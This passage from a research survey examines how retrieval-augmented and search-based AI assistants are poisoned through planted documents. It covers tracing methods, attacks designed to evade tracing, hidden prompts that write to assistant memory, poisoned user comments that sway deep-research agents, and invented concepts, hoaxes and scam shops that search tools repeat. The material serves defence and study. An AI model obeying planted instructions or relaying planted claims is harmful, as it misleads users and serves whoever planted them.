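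Making fewer calls does not always save time, because each call has to process a whole group and TracLLM repeats the scoring with 20 random orders. With 50 passages per question on Natural Questions, TracLLM took 144 seconds per case. Shapley values for individual passages took 304 seconds and were equally accurate. Testing each passage alone took 1.8 seconds and found 87% of the planted passages, compared with TracLLM's 89%. The extra computation helped more when two passages had to act together. TracLLM then found 91% of them, while testing each passage alone found 36%.

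Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the program always finds the responsible passages. It must use exact Shapley values and return at least as many passages as are responsible. The wrong answer must also either require all the responsible passages or need only one of them, whichever one it is, and the proof doesn't cover mixtures of these two cases. The program they tested estimates the Shapley values from a sample of orders, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

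TracLLM returns a fixed number of passages, five by default. When each question had one planted passage, it found that passage 92% of the time, but about four of the five passages it returned had not been planted. The results are therefore better treated as passages to check than as passages to delete. If more than five passages caused the wrong answer, the operator can remove the first five and run the search again. In a test with ten hidden instructions, this took about two runs on average and cut attack success from 79% to 1%.

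### Using attention to save time

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these calls by measuring attention. Unlike the AV Filter, it starts from an answer already known to be wrong. It gives an open model the passages followed by that answer, then measures the attention from the answer to the five words or word parts in each passage that receive the most.

Passages that support the same answer split the model's attention, which makes each one harder to detect. AttnTrace therefore measures attention on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If five of 50 passages are planted, a sample of 20 contains two of them on average, so each receives a larger share of the attention.

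A wrong answer can be traced even when the model that produced it is closed. When GPT-5 answered Natural Questions with three planted passages per question, AttnTrace found 97% of the planted passages using attention weights from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five passages it identified cut attack success from 42% to 4%, the same rate as with no attack.

In one real case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of an online research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and gave the section containing the instruction the top rank.

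Wang and colleagues ran all four methods. The table gives the share of planted passages that each one found and the seconds it took per case:

| Method | False facts, Natural Questions | Hidden instructions, MuSiQue | One instruction split into four pieces, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 99%, 170 s | 42%, 372 s | 12%, 362 s |
| TracLLM | 89%, 144 s | 77%, 404 s | Not reported |
| AttnTrace | 96%, 8.5 s | 81%, 22 s | 87%, 22 s |
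| RAGOrigin | 99%, 3.7 s | 81%, 9 s | 37%, 9 s |

The 81% in the middle column is close to the maximum for a method that returns five passages, because the inserted instructions overlapped about six passages. RAGOrigin was the fastest method and at least matched AttnTrace on the two ordinary attacks, but it missed most of the split instruction. An operator rarely knows which kind of attack took place, but could run both methods in about half a minute. The times for RAGForensics depend heavily on the set-up, since Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about as long as RAGOrigin.

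### Attackers who know about the tracing

The designers of three methods tested them against attackers who knew how the tracing worked. In the RAGForensics tests, some planted passages were written to convince the judge that they were harmless, and others also contained the correct answer. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of these passages. The RAGOrigin tests used three ways of lowering the scores it assigns to planted passages. On Natural Questions, it missed almost none of them and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean passages.

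To test AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues optimised a planted text to produce the false answer while attracting little of the model's attention. The attack succeeded on 94–98% of 50 questions, and AttnTrace ranked the planted text first in every successful case. Evading tracing is difficult because a planted text must influence the answer to be useful, and tracing measures that influence.

Such results depend on which attacks the designers thought of. RAGForensics passed both of its own adaptive tests but failed against refusal attacks that were not designed to evade it.

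### Wrong answers without a planted document

Tracing identifies the documents that influenced an answer, but it doesn't show whether anyone meant to mislead. For example, Wang and colleagues used TracLLM to trace the advice to put glue in pizza sauce back to a joke on a forum. Finding the joke is useful to an engineer, but the joke wasn't an attack on the system.

A model can also misread a true document. For example, a page might say that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, met the head of OpenAI, and the model might answer that Cook runs OpenAI. TracLLM and AttnTrace would probably rank that page first, and deleting it would remove an accurate source. RAGForensics partly guards against this by removing the flagged passages and running the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, it treats the error as not caused by an attack. This works if the judge reads the page correctly,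 but by default the judge is the same model that gave the wrong answer, so it may repeat the mistake and flag the page.

RAGOrigin's clustering step always produces two groups, so it always labels some passages as poisoned, even when none are. The operator therefore needs a separate way to decide whether an attack took place. RAGOrigin also missed 45–48% of PoisonedRAG's passages when Zhang and colleagues limited it to the five retrieved passages, probably because all five were often planted and the clustering labelled about half of them clean.

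One-sided selections, such as the 40 office-leaning posts in Usman's experiment, are even harder to trace because no single document causes the wrong answer. TracLLM would identify only five of the 40. RAGForensics might flag all of them, since each one leads towards the answer, and would then delete one honest side of the debate from the corpus.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that RAGForensics cannot trace attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of a chosen one, because the reported answer then contains too little information about the passages that caused it.

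### Missing and false reports

Users ask questions because they don't know the answers, so many will not recognise a plausible false one. If one in 100 users who receive a wrong answer reports it, the system has to give that answer 69 times before the chance of at least one report reaches 50%. An attack on a rarely asked question could go unnoticed indefinitely.

A detector could trigger tracing without a user's report, and tracing can also make detectors more accurate. In one test, DataSentinel, a detector for hidden instructions, flagged every long document, including all the clean ones. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of clean cases and missed 0–21% of attacks, depending on the type. The combination would help with hidden instructions but not with ordinary false statements, and it takes about 20 seconds per answer, which is too slow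 for most live systems.

Zhang and colleagues assume that users report honestly, but an attacker could report the correct answer "Sam Altman" as wrong. The RAGForensics judge does not consider whether an answer is true, so it would flag the accurate passages that name him. A system that deleted flagged documents automatically would then delete accurate ones. The operator should confirm that an answer is wrong before tracing it, and have someone read the flagged documents before deleting them.

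### If the attacker plants again

Removing the poisoned passages protects the reported question only until an attacker plants new ones, and a language model can reword the old passages in seconds. If users report one wrong answer in 100, each new set of passages could mislead dozens of people before someone reports it.

The removed passages are more useful as training examples for a monitor such as RevPRAG than as a blocklist, because blocking exact copies would not stop reworded ones. They are also clues to where the attack came from, and Zhang and colleagues propose using traced passages to find and replace unreliable sources. The four methods don't identify who wrote a text, so this works only if the operator recorded which website, account or supplier each document came from.

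With such records, the operator can check everything else from the same source and stop accepting its documents. This could end an attack on a company archive where every contributor has a verified account, but on the open web the attacker can return under another name.

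## Observations of assistants in use

Companies have begun planting text for AI assistants as marketing. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft published a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic. Its researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all written to make an assistant remember a company or its website as a trusted source.

The prompts were hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company in later conversations. Someone who asked for a product recommendation weeks later might get that company's name without knowing why. Some prompts inserted whole passages of advertising, and several promoted health or financial sites. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Free software makes such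 buttons easy to add to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts and didn't report how many people clicked or what share of the prompts an assistant stored. It said only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The count also comes from links in emails, so it doesn't measure how common these buttons are on the web.

### Microsoft's protections

A Microsoft post lists four protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services. They block known patterns of prompt injection, separate the user's instructions from outside content, let users view and delete stored memories, and monitor for new kinds of attack. The post gives no success or false-positive rates. The closest thing to a result is Microsoft's statement that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours, but the post doesn't link this improvement to a particular protection.

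Separating instructions from outside content may help less here than with a poisoned web page, because the planted request arrives in the box where users type and looks like the user's own. A probe that checks documents before the assistant writes to memory could miss it for the same reason. Memory controls don't have this weakness, but they only help users who think to check them. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and suggests that companies search their email for links that carry this kind of prompt.

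Many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has stored one of these sites as trustworthy might also trust anything a visitor writes there.

### Comments that research agents keep retrieving

Comments can influence an assistant even without a planted memory. Deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and then write a report, often retrieve pages that anyone can add to. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source agents on 176 questions across 11 subjects, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. For at least ten of the 11 subjects, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more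 questions. A single comment could therefore affect answers to questions its writer had never seen.

The researchers used software to intercept the agents' search results and add about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the extract from one page, without posting anything online. The agent Co-STORM received the altered extract in 60.6% of runs and named the product or business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. No report named it when the search engine did not return the altered page. In another test, the agents read full Reddit threads, and the added text made up at most 4% of what they read. Their reports still named the product or business in 30–53% of the runs that included the added text.

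An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 67–100% of the reports whose agent had received the text, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without posting false text on the live web, so they examined only the sources that those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only three of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research's. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's agent avoids such pages, which would be a strong defence against this attack, or reads them without citing them.

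Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on the open-source agents. Discarding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because people's experiences are often the best evidence about a restaurant or a subscription. Simple checks for unusual text, in the retrieved pages or in the finished report, did not reliably detect the poisoning.

After an early version of the study came out, several online communities reported posts written to manipulate AI answers and changed their moderation in response. One of these communities discusses medical supplements. To estimate the possible harm, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. In 10% of cases, altering one page led it to recommend a nonexistent compound. The communities' reports are evidence of real campaigns, but the 10% figure comes from a simulation and doesn't measure how often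 those campaigns worked.

Websites that host comments have their own defences. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, includes Reddit's response. The company said it had long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and could ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. That check would not stop a person paid to write comments.

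### An invented concept on ten search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did publish their text on the live web. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, they first asked ten AI search tools the same 120 questions in March 2026 and recorded the sources each tool cited. Each tool's 20 most-cited websites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, and many of these sites accept posts from the public. When the researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 such platforms, 15 had only low or medium barriers to both.

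In April they published 27 articles on three subjects, using platforms that the tools already cited often. One subject was an invented engineering idea, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The articles contained made-up names and figures, which let the researchers recognise their own material in an answer. Eight of the ten tools cited the invention within seven days:

| Search tool | Cited a planted article | Repeated a planted detail |
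|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (five answers only) | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | Never | Never |

These percentages count only answers from the day each tool first cited a planted article onward. Over the full week and all three subjects, the tools cited a planted article in 17.5% of answers and repeated a planted detail in 7.5%. Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated their details, so counting citations alone would overstate the effect on what users read.

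The planted articles on the other two subjects did much worse, with only three tools citing each set. Wenxin, Qwen and Perplexity cited the articles giving an opinion about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen cited those about an invented keyboard. People had already written a great deal about the future of programmers, so the planted articles on it had competition. The keyboard was as new to the web as the engineering idea, but the questions about it asked for comparisons and buying advice, which the tools could also give using real keyboards. Liu and colleagues do not settle on one explanation, because the subject, the amount of existing material and the type of question all changed together.

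Southern's (2026) statement in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that other topics "mostly didn't land" is true of the first three subjects but not of a follow-up in Liu and colleagues' paper. For the follow-up, they invented ten more topics, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. At least one tool cited or repeated the material for nine of the ten. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The tenth topic, a scented storage box, probably failed because the tools misread its name and answered about something else. DeepSeek again cited none of the posts, but the study doesn't show why.

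Invented subjects are easy targets because no correct documents compete with the planted ones. The web had none about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, whereas the enlarged corpora in RSB contained correct documents as well as poisoned ones.

The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the next four days. An operator who traces a wrong answer to a web page and has the page taken down may therefore also need to clear stored copies from the search system.

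Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing service $14 to promote another invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the service had published 13 posts, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its details. This shows that an attacker needs neither technical skill nor much money, but a single purchase is not enough to estimate how often such services succeed.

Liu and colleagues suggest three defences for search tools: limiting how much any one website contributes to an answer, giving less weight to recent posts of uncertain origin, and looking for groups of similar posts that appear together. They did not test any of these defences, and they warn that the first could worsen answers to narrow questions for which only one specialised site has good information. They also did not test the correction to attention heads that made small models choose promoted pages less often.

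### One page on a subject with no other sources

Liu and colleagues usually published several articles on each subject. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested whether one page was enough. A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information. The researchers created 56, each with one page of harmless invented claims, such as a report that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers.

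The page appeared in 31% of answers. In nearly all of these, the assistant used the page's content and linked to it. The type of website had the largest effect:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

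The zeros in the bottom row suggest that ordinary search indexing works as a defence, because an assistant can't read a page that its search engine hasn't indexed. The defence is weak, since anybody can submit a page to Google. The established site also differed from the new ones in age, hosting and links from other sites, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these features.

Neither the choice of assistant nor the tone of the question made a statistically significant difference to how often the page appeared, although effects smaller than a doubling or halving of the odds remain possible. Among answers that used the page, however, 41% expressed some doubt about its invented claims after a sceptical question, compared with 16% after a neutral one. Across all three tones, the figure was 26.8%.

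Pages that supported a conspiracy theory appeared least often, which was the one hint of a safeguard, and pages about a recent event appeared most often. Guerra and colleagues think that loaded questions may make the assistants more cautious, and that pages about recent events may appear more often because search engines favour new pages. They could not test either explanation from outside the assistants.

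The users in this experiment already knew the invented term and asked about it directly. In a real campaign, somebody would first have to spread the term. The 31% therefore measures how often an assistant passes on a planted page when a user asks about its subject, not how often ordinary users encounter one.

### Hoaxes and a fictional company

Pranksters and journalists have produced similar results under less controlled conditions. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, describes an experiment by Reddit users who invented a story that US Vice President JD Vance had bitten President Donald Trump and given him rabies. They supported it with fake posts, screenshots and an imitation website, and AI search tools repeated it. Tom's Guide reported one such false answer, from the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI, in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.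 A BBC journalist also got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot-dog eater.

The rabies story shows that well-known subjects can be vulnerable too. Trump and Vance are among the most written-about people in the world, but the claim was new, and reliable outlets rarely deny events that nobody has suggested. A search for the claim could therefore return mostly the hoax.

False text can mislead an assistant even when its writer wasn't targeting one. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) recounts how the investigative reporter came to believe he had missed something major in a story he was finishing. Google's AI answers had drawn on the website of a legally registered company, but the site's content was fictional. A defence that looks for signs of an attack on the assistant, such as hidden instructions or several copies of one claim, might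 miss such a site.

### Fake shops in shopping answers

In the largest of these tests, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. Its questions included where to buy a brand's products and what the brand's regional websites were. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, relays the results that The Verge reported in November 2026. A site counted as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, used the name of one that had closed, or sold counterfeit goods.

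| Assistant | Answers that showed a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a test covering 6,795 answers. If each assistant gave a third of them, about 610 showed a risky site. Of the answers showing a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of cases.

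Scam sites were most likely to displace smaller brands, and questions about regional websites produced more risky answers than some other questions did. The percentages therefore depend on which brands and questions Podqi chose, and ordinary shoppers might see scam sites more or less often.

Earlier in the year, the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found the same problem in ChatGPT, as TechSpot's *PSA* reported in June. Some of the sites copied the defunct websites of well-known brands to steal bank details. Neither test shows whether the scammers designed their sites for AI assistants. Scammers have long tried to make fake shops rank well in ordinary search engines, and an assistant that relies on search results can find them there.

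Gemini's 4% doesn't prove that it has the best defence, because Podqi tested only finished products, which differ in their search engines, ranking of results, safety filters and models. The audit of GPT-5.6 inside Codex had the same limitation. Perplexity's higher figure in Podqi's test probably doesn't come from showing more sources, since Liu and colleagues found that it cited about ten per question, compared with almost 13 for ChatGPT. To attribute a result to a particular defence, a vendor would need to run the same shopping questions with that defence switched on and off, and report how many genuine shops it removed along with the fake ones.
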